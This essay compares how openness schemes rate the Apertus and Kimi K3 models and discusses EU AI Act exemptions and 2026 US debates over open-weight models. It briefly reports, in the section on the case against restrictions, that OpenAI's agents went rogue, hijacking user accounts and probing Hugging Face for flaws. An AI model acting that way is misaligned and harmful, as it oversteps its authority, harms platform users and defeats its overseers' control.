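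Of the verdicts below, only the index positions are official. The others come from applying each scheme's published rules to these entries, since the OSI doesn't judge individual systems and the MOF leaves classification to developers.

| Scheme | Apertus | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| OSAID 1.0 | Probably passes | Fails |
| MOF | Probably Class I | No class |
| European Open Source AI Index | 2nd of 123 | Not listed; Kimi K2.5 is 82nd |
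| Digital public goods standard | Uncertain | Fails |
| Mozilla's framework | No verdict | No verdict |

Apertus seems to have everything the OSAID requires. It could still fail if any download terms remove freedoms the Apache licence grants, or if some of the code is missing.

Apertus's MOF class depends partly on its documentation. In September 2025 the index listed a technical report but no preprint, so on a strict reading Apertus lacked the research paper that Class I requires. The developers posted a preprint soon afterwards, which supplied the missing paper without changing the model. Class I also requires them to release their evaluation code and data and to put open licences on their reports and cards.

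The digital public goods standard could be harder for Apertus to meet because of its training data. Much of this data is filtered web text that still belongs to the people who wrote it. The MOF accepts unlicensed datasets, but the alliance requires an open licence. Whether Apertus qualifies may depend on whether the alliance accepts a licence on the collection as a whole or also considers the rights to each page. The developers would also have to apply and answer the questions about harm.

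Kimi K3 fails the OSAID on both its data and its licence, and the licence also rules out any MOF class. K3 wasn't on the European Open Source AI Index as of the index's latest update, a month after Moonshot released the weights. The nearest guide is the index's entry for an older Moonshot model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists public weights, a model card, a preprint and a description of the hardware, but no base weights and no code in the model's GitHub repository. K3 would probably do better on code, since Moonshot has published some of its training infrastructure.

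Kimi K2.5's rank of 82nd in the index is less precise than it looks. The model is one of nine neighbouring models, from Starling to Bielik, listed in reverse alphabetical order. They are probably tied, in which case Kimi K2.5 could equally be ranked 77th or 85th.

If Moonshot replaced K3's licence with the ordinary MIT licence and released nothing else, K3 would still fail the OSAID because of the data. Under the MOF, it could go from no class to Class III if Moonshot had already published evaluation results and a data card. The new licence would matter a great deal to a large hosting company. It would make little difference to a small start-up, which can already use the model for free, and it would not help an auditor find the source of a bias.

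Apertus does better than K3 under every scheme that gives a verdict. None of these schemes measures capability, so a customer who needs a model that can work through a long programming task may still reasonably choose K3.

### Why counting open components misleads

Mozilla's framework doesn't give a total score, though a reader could make one by counting the open entries. The two counts below only illustrate what that would produce.

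If a model gets one point for each of the Radboud index's fourteen features that it clearly satisfies, Apertus gets ten, based on its entry from September 2025, and Kimi K2.5 gets four. This is not the index's own scoring method. The order is reasonable, but the numbers don't mean that Apertus is two and a half times as open. Kimi K2.5's four points include the weights, which are all that many companies want.

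The count also rewards easy additions as much as more important ones. In September 2025, Apertus was missing a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper and a package for Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Adding all three would have earned it three points, as many as a model gets for releasing both sets of training data and the training code. A developer trying to raise its score would start with a preprint, because publishing one is far easier than giving away a dataset.

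The second illustration is a score that gives one point for each of the fifteen model components in Mozilla's diagram, seven of which are code. A laboratory that published all its code, but no data or weights, would get seven points, although nobody else could run its model. A laboratory that published only its fine-tuned weights, architecture and inference code would get three, although thousands of companies could build on its work. If the diagram had one entry for code and seven for weights, the second laboratory might score higher, even though neither had changed what it released.

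Licences create a further problem for scores that add up points. A non-commercial licence on the weights is a single entry in an inventory, so it would lower the total by only one point, but it can make nearly everything else worthless to a business.

A model's rank can also change without the model becoming more open. The European Open Source AI Index ranked Apertus fourth in April 2026 and second in August, though it assessed the same version of the model both times. The rise might be due to new documentation or to a change in the entries for BLOOMZ and OLMo, which had ranked above Apertus. Readers can find the cause by checking the individual features, which is a good reason to publish them with any score.

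Plotting each component separately is one way to avoid a misleading total. Basdevant and colleagues include a suggestion from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who drew triangular charts with separate axes for code, data and weights. On such a chart, K3 would reach far along the weights axis but barely leave the centre on the data axis. Viewers can see this difference without deciding how much data should count relative to weights.

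### Mozilla's review of sixteen releases

Mozilla has published its own comparison of sixteen open releases, which it reviewed in August 2026. It marked what each included as "yes", "partial / gated" or "no". None came with the "data recipe" that the OSI's definition requires.

Mozilla calls the sixteen models "notable" on its web page but doesn't explain there how it chose them. The choice could easily have determined the result. Mozilla generally counts a model as open if people can download its weights, and the best-known models of this kind come from companies that keep their data secret. A list that began with university and nonprofit models would probably have looked quite different.

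The same web page includes a likely counterexample, Apertus, the Swiss national model that Krikorian praises as fully open. Either Apertus was not among the sixteen, or it fell short in some way that the page doesn't explain. In 2024, the OSI's volunteers also found five models that passed. The finding is good evidence about sixteen prominent releases, but it doesn't show that no model meets the OSAID or that none could.

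Mozilla also seems to have mixed up two definitions. Its caption lists "the OSI definition, ten points", beginning with free redistribution and source code. These are the ten points of the older Open Source Definition for software. None of them mentions training data, so the caption doesn't support the headline. The requirement for data information comes from the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

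The finding may still be right, since Mozilla may have used the OSAID to judge the data and printed the wrong list. But the two definitions can give opposite results. The Open Source Initiative notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, and warns that this doesn't mean they meet the OSAID. A company with such a licence could claim to meet several of the ten printed points but fail the OSAID because it had disclosed nothing about its data.

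### Choosing between a test, a score and a description

A yes-or-no test is most useful to people who reuse other people's work. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends such a test by arguing that blurring the line between what is and isn't open source would disrupt open innovation. Programmers can combine hundreds of open source components without negotiating over each one because the label guarantees the same basic freedoms. If "open source" meant "fairly open", they would have to check each component first.

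Mozilla accepts this argument more readily than its framework might suggest. Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* endorsed the OSAID on the grounds that a binary definition gives developers, advocates and regulators precision and helps to fight openwashing. Mozilla also called the definition one of several possible approaches and expected the OSI to refine it. It therefore doesn't object to pass marks in general, although it declined to put one in its own framework.

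The drawback of a binary test is that it gives very different models the same result. Kimi K3 and a closed model such as Claude both fail the OSAID, although a hospital can run only Kimi K3 on its own computers. BLOOM also fails, although researchers can study it far more thoroughly than either.

How well a binary test can be enforced also depends on how it is checked. The alliance has the strictest rules and reviews every applicant, but it has approved just three AI systems. The Radboud researchers cover 123 models by collecting public evidence themselves, without needing the developers' cooperation. The Linux Foundation's tool could cover any number of models because developers fill in the answers, but this also makes it easy for them to exaggerate. The OSI has the best-known test but leaves others to apply it. A procurement officer who wrote "must meet the OSAID" into a contract would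 have to find her own expert to decide whether a supplier's data information was sufficient.

Scores cover more models and show more differences between them, but they depend on weightings that few readers examine. They may also encourage developers to release whatever earns points most easily. Under the MOF, a developer can't make up for a missing dataset by publishing a paper, because every item in a class is compulsory. But a developer that can't meet one requirement for Class III, perhaps because its lawyers insist on a list of forbidden uses, gets no credit under the MOF for anything else it opens.

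Mozilla's framework can record precisely how K3 differs from Claude and BLOOM, but it doesn't provide a rule for accepting or rejecting a model. It is probably most practical to keep an inventory with links to the evidence, as the Radboud researchers do, and apply a separate test for each decision. A hospital that wants to run a model privately might require downloadable weights and a licence that permits medical use, which K3 could meet. A university studying where bias comes from might also require the training data and checkpoints, which would exclude K3 but not Apertus.

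## What the framework can do for lawmakers

A rule that treats open models more leniently than closed ones has to define "open", and a single licence clause can then determine which duties a developer has. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule. The United States has no equivalent, but its government spent much of the second half of 2026 considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, partly because of Kimi K3. K3 is therefore a good release to examine under both systems.

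### The European exemption

Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must keep technical documentation about how they trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

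Providers of free and open source models don't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies, or appoint the representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify for these exemptions, they must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. They must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

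The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify that anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying. A provider may check users' identities for security reasons, but may not turn people away because of their country of origin. The licence can require credit, and can require modified versions to carry the same terms. It does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, demands extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

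The provider can't charge for the model indirectly either. The Commission counts it as charging if academics use a model for free but businesses have to pay, if customers must buy support to get it, or if the model is available only on a website of the provider's that carries paid advertisements. Collecting personal data in return for access generally counts too. Selling optional support or a premium version doesn't count as charging for the model.

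Kimi K3 almost certainly fails the licence condition, because its hosting clause requires large companies that sell access to language models to sign a separate agreement. If posting the weights for anyone to download puts K3 on the European market, as it probably does, Moonshot would therefore have to provide the technical documentation and the information for other companies, and appoint an EU representative. The hosting clause would benefit the start-up that wants to assess insurance claims. It doesn't restrict the start-up's business, but it means Moonshot would have to give the start-up more information than the developer of an open source model would.

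Meta's Llama licence fails more plainly, because its limit on monthly users closely matches an example the Commission gives. RAIL licences, which list prohibited harmful uses, are harder to judge. One paragraph of the guidelines allows no restrictions on use beyond requirements to give credit and to redistribute under matching terms, but a later one permits safety restrictions that are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A ban on automated decisions that damage people's legal rights might well pass, though it is harder to predict whether a blanket ban on military use would. BLOOM, which has a RAIL licence, could therefore count as open source under EU law even though the Open Source Initiative's volunteers found that its licence disqualified it.

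The table compares the Commission's conditions with the entries in Mozilla's framework.

| Entry in Mozilla's framework | Role in the EU exemption |
|---|---|
| Weights | Must be public |
| Architecture | Information about it must be public |
| Documentation | Must cover inputs and outputs, abilities, limits, and what people need to build the model into a product |
| Licence | Must allow free access, use, modification and distribution |
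| Type of release | Open to anyone, though identity checks are allowed |
| Training data | None; every provider must publish a summary anyway |
| Code for training, data processing and evaluation | None |
| Intermediate checkpoints and reward models | None |
| Chips and other infrastructure | Only instructions about what the model needs |
| System prompt, filters and interface | None |

An assessor could use the first five entries of a completed inventory to check most of the conditions. The framework has no entry for how the provider makes money from the model, so she would still need to find that out separately.

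Under these conditions, Apertus gets the same treatment as a model with public weights, an Apache licence and a secret training process. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, justify this partly by assuming that a model is already highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The low scores of DeepSeek and Alibaba in the Foundation Model Transparency Index give reason to doubt this assumption. A secretive developer with a suitable licence would also gain more from the exemption than the developers of Apertus, who have already published much of what the technical documentation would contain.

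### Models with systemic risk

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Engineers usually estimate this number for a language model by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 35 trillion tokens, would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13), or about 1.05 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. K3 is large enough that it could well exceed the threshold too. If so, switching to the MIT licence wouldn't remove any of Moonshot's current duties.

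Recital 104 states that transparency and an open licence aren't sufficient grounds to excuse the provider of a systemic-risk model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must also notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, whether or not it is open source. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become a provider itself takes on the same duties.

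Some of the Commission's powers suit closed models better than open ones. It can require a provider to recall a model from the market, but Moonshot could only take down its own files and could not retrieve the copies. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The prospect of a fine is more useful for open models because it gives developers a reason to test a model before publishing its weights.

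These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot released K3's weights. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

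The exemption is unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendments from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI rules. The exemption's exact boundaries are less certain because the guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, and a court could disagree.

### Washington in the summer of 2026

In the United States, the argument was about whether American companies should be able to use models like K3 at all. The government had already intervened in June, when it suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds and persuaded OpenAI to withhold its latest one (Baker, 2026, *Europe and Open Source AI*). It lifted the controls within weeks.

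Within days of K3's announcement on 16 July, US officials were discussing how to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, lists limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings among the options. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. On 21 July, SiliconANGLE reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers (*US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026).

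The break-in at Hugging Face gave supporters of open models an example of their own. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in its response, but accounts of the model's role differ. Shen (2026) writes in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that the model helped contain the attack. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), the company's staff contained the attack before using the model to work out what had happened. EconoTimes' later account is less dramatic, but the investigators still needed a model that would do the work.

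On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories in early August, and Microsoft later put the number above 270. Mozilla, Meta, Google and Nvidia signed, and OpenAI added its name later. The Columbia Institute of Global Politics treats the letter as a response to the breach, whereas Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes it to the shock of K3. The letter mentions neither, but its emphasis on American leadership fits Axios' explanation better.

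Company leaders also spoke out individually. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to oppose a ban (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a position that rejected a ban but asked for other controls.

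In September the Open Source Initiative backed a statement from the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group, calling for more American investment in open models. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) gives local control and lower costs as the main reasons. The statement covers both open-weight models and open source AI. The Open Source Initiative insists on the difference between the two in its definitions, but evidently sees benefits in both.

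In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found that by mid-October the government had not banned these models or put their developers on the Entity List over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Zhou describes a narrower response that combines procurement bans, technical defences and support for American open models. One technical defence came from Anthropic, which stopped users from editing a conversation's history and so made Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

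A joint report in November from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes broadly similar recommendations. Its headings list building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit extraction and working with allies.

### The case for restricting open weights

The strongest practical argument is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. Even the companies behind the July letter accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments can still use export controls, but only at the right chokepoints. A rule that applies after publication cannot keep the weights from anyone who already has a copy.

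Amodei's main example of a mistake that would matter comes from biology. In the position published by Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. If he is right, it wouldn't help much that defenders can use the same model, as people usually reply, because they would still have to manufacture and distribute the defence. He wants safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

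The House committee is more concerned about dependence on China. Its chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committee argues that Chinese developers, with state support, are now undercutting American ones in the same way and have started to charge for what they once gave away. This argument resembles a trade complaint about dumping, in which a company sells below cost to drive out rivals and then raises its prices.

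Recent events fit part of this account. K3's hosting clause is a way to charge, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August. But a customer who has downloaded K3 can keep running it under the terms already granted, or replace it without sending engineers to thousands of radio masts. The comparison is stronger for companies that have fine-tuned a Chinese model, built their tools around it and come to rely on new versions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the low price comes from subsidy. The committee itself says the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price customers want.

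The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. K3's inventory lists the training data as closed, so outsiders can search the model's behaviour and internals for something harmful, but they can't check whether Moonshot put it in the training text. The same is true of most American open-weight models, so this is as much an argument for opening training data as for avoiding Chinese models.

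### The case against

The signatories of the July letter argue that open weights increase competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application builders. They also say that customers who run their own models can control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Many signatories would profit from open weights, including Nvidia, which sells the chips, and the hosting companies. But OpenAI and Google also signed, even though they earn money from closed models. Anthropic has an interest in opposing open weights, though Amodei denies that he is trying to protect its closed models from competition.

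Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, makes the case for European independence. She thinks the American suspensions in June showed that decisions made elsewhere can cut Europe off from the best models overnight. No government could have switched off a model that Europeans were already running on their own machines. But she doesn't think downloading a model is enough. A country that adopts a Chinese model without taking part in its development learns little about how to maintain or replace it, so she recommends having an exit plan.

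The companies argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need comparably strong models. Hugging Face is their best example. A closed provider could meet the same need by giving trusted defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. That works for organisations the provider has already vetted, but a small company under attack may not have time to apply.

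They also argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. The breach supports this point too. According to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, also thinks the incident counts against keeping powerful models closed. The incident shows that closed weights didn't prevent the harm, but not that releasing them would have been safer.

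Mishcon de Reya is also sceptical about some of Anthropic's reasons. The firm points out that AI companies have themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books, which makes their complaints about distillation awkward. It adds that Anthropic sells to the American military, so its concern about China is about which state has the capability, which is more a matter of national policy than of safety. Neither criticism addresses the worry about biology, which would apply to a model from any country.

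Amodei and the companies behind the letter agree on more than the public dispute suggested. They all oppose a blanket ban on open weights and object to unlawful extraction. They differ mainly over what should happen before a release. If the government required safety tests, the developer of a model that failed them might never be able to publish its weights, whereas in the letter, the companies ask only for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

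### Would more detail change a legal decision?

Nobel and colleagues think that vague language has made extreme policies more likely. Governments targeted narrow categories of software, such as strong encryption or programs that unlock DVDs, and never came close to outlawing open source software as such. Policymakers who treat the openness of AI as one property can more easily imagine prohibiting all of it. The article's American examples are the NTIA's 2024 report, which was almost entirely about weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which more or less equates open source with open weights.

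The paper makes the same criticism of the EU's AI Act, but it is only partly fair. The Act does reduce openness to a licence, the weights and some information. But open source providers must still publish a summary of the content used for training because, according to the Commission, releasing a model may reveal little about its data. This reasoning treats the model and its data as separate components, although the Act considers only a few components.

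Nobel and colleagues divide AI into eight components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational control and records, applications, and the people involved. They then consider liability, competition, intellectual property, trade and government support. A detailed inventory seems to help much more in some of these areas than in others.

Mozilla's framework could help a lot in a liability case. Suppose the chatbot run by the tenants' charity gives bad advice and a tenant loses her deposit. A court deciding who should pay would want to know who wrote the system prompt, who chose the handbook passages and who kept the logs. The public weights show only that the developer didn't control this copy. The framework includes the prompt and the usage records, but not who is responsible for each. The eight-part list's entry for operational control comes closer to what the court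 needs.

Export control needs less detail. Officials mainly need to know whether the weights are already public, because someone in a country under sanctions can copy K3 as easily as a model with an MIT licence. They would also need to know how capable the model is and where it came from, and Mozilla's inventory includes neither. The framework therefore couldn't have settled the dispute over K3, since the House committee is concerned about Chinese influence, low prices and growing capability.

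The framework's detail matters most for public funding, because a government can choose which components to pay for. A health ministry and a research council need different components, and each could take its grant conditions directly from Mozilla's list.

The council would also have to decide how openly to release each item. Nobel and colleagues mention an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. Researchers could find the images because the dataset was public, but publishing it also helped to spread them. A grant might reasonably require screening before release, or limit access to sensitive material to vetted researchers. The framework defines no levels of openness, so the council would have to write such conditions itself.

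For safety laws, the timing of a duty may matter more than the list of components. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep monitoring their models after release. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight frontier models could not meet this requirement, because nobody can patch or supervise every copy. A developer can, however, finish a safety test before it publishes anything. Lawmakers could apply the same distinction to the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, three plans in Congress to regulate the most advanced models. A bill that required developers to control every later copy would amount to a ban on open weights, even if it never mentioned openness, while a duty that ends at release would leave room for them.

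### Evidence that lawmakers have used it

The Columbia institute promotes the framework as a shared language for policymakers, but its announcement names no legislature or agency that has adopted it. The EU's rules have other origins. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the preprint appeared. The Commission wrote its guidelines more than a year after the preprint, but based the conditions in them on the Act's wording.

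In 2024, a bipartisan task force in the US House of Representatives took an approach close to the framework's. In a passage that Nobel and colleagues quote, it described a "continuum" of availability and noted that developers can open some parts of a model while keeping others closed. This is weak evidence of the framework's influence, because researchers had been describing degrees of openness since at least 2023.

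Baker's advice to the EU suggests why adoption of Mozilla's framework may be slow. Although she led Mozilla for more than 25 years, its framework isn't among the three schemes she recommends. She wants projects to meet the Open Source AI Definition before they receive public money, and to get more funding and computing time if they reach a higher class of the Model Openness Framework or meet the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard. All three schemes produce a definite result, which officials need when deciding whether to fund a project.

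She also proposes that an EU body, perhaps the AI Office, publish criteria for companies that claim the open source exemption. A provider could support its claim with an inventory of how it released its weights, architecture, documentation and licence, how it charges, and how much computing it used in training. The AI Office could then check the inventory and decide whether the provider qualified.
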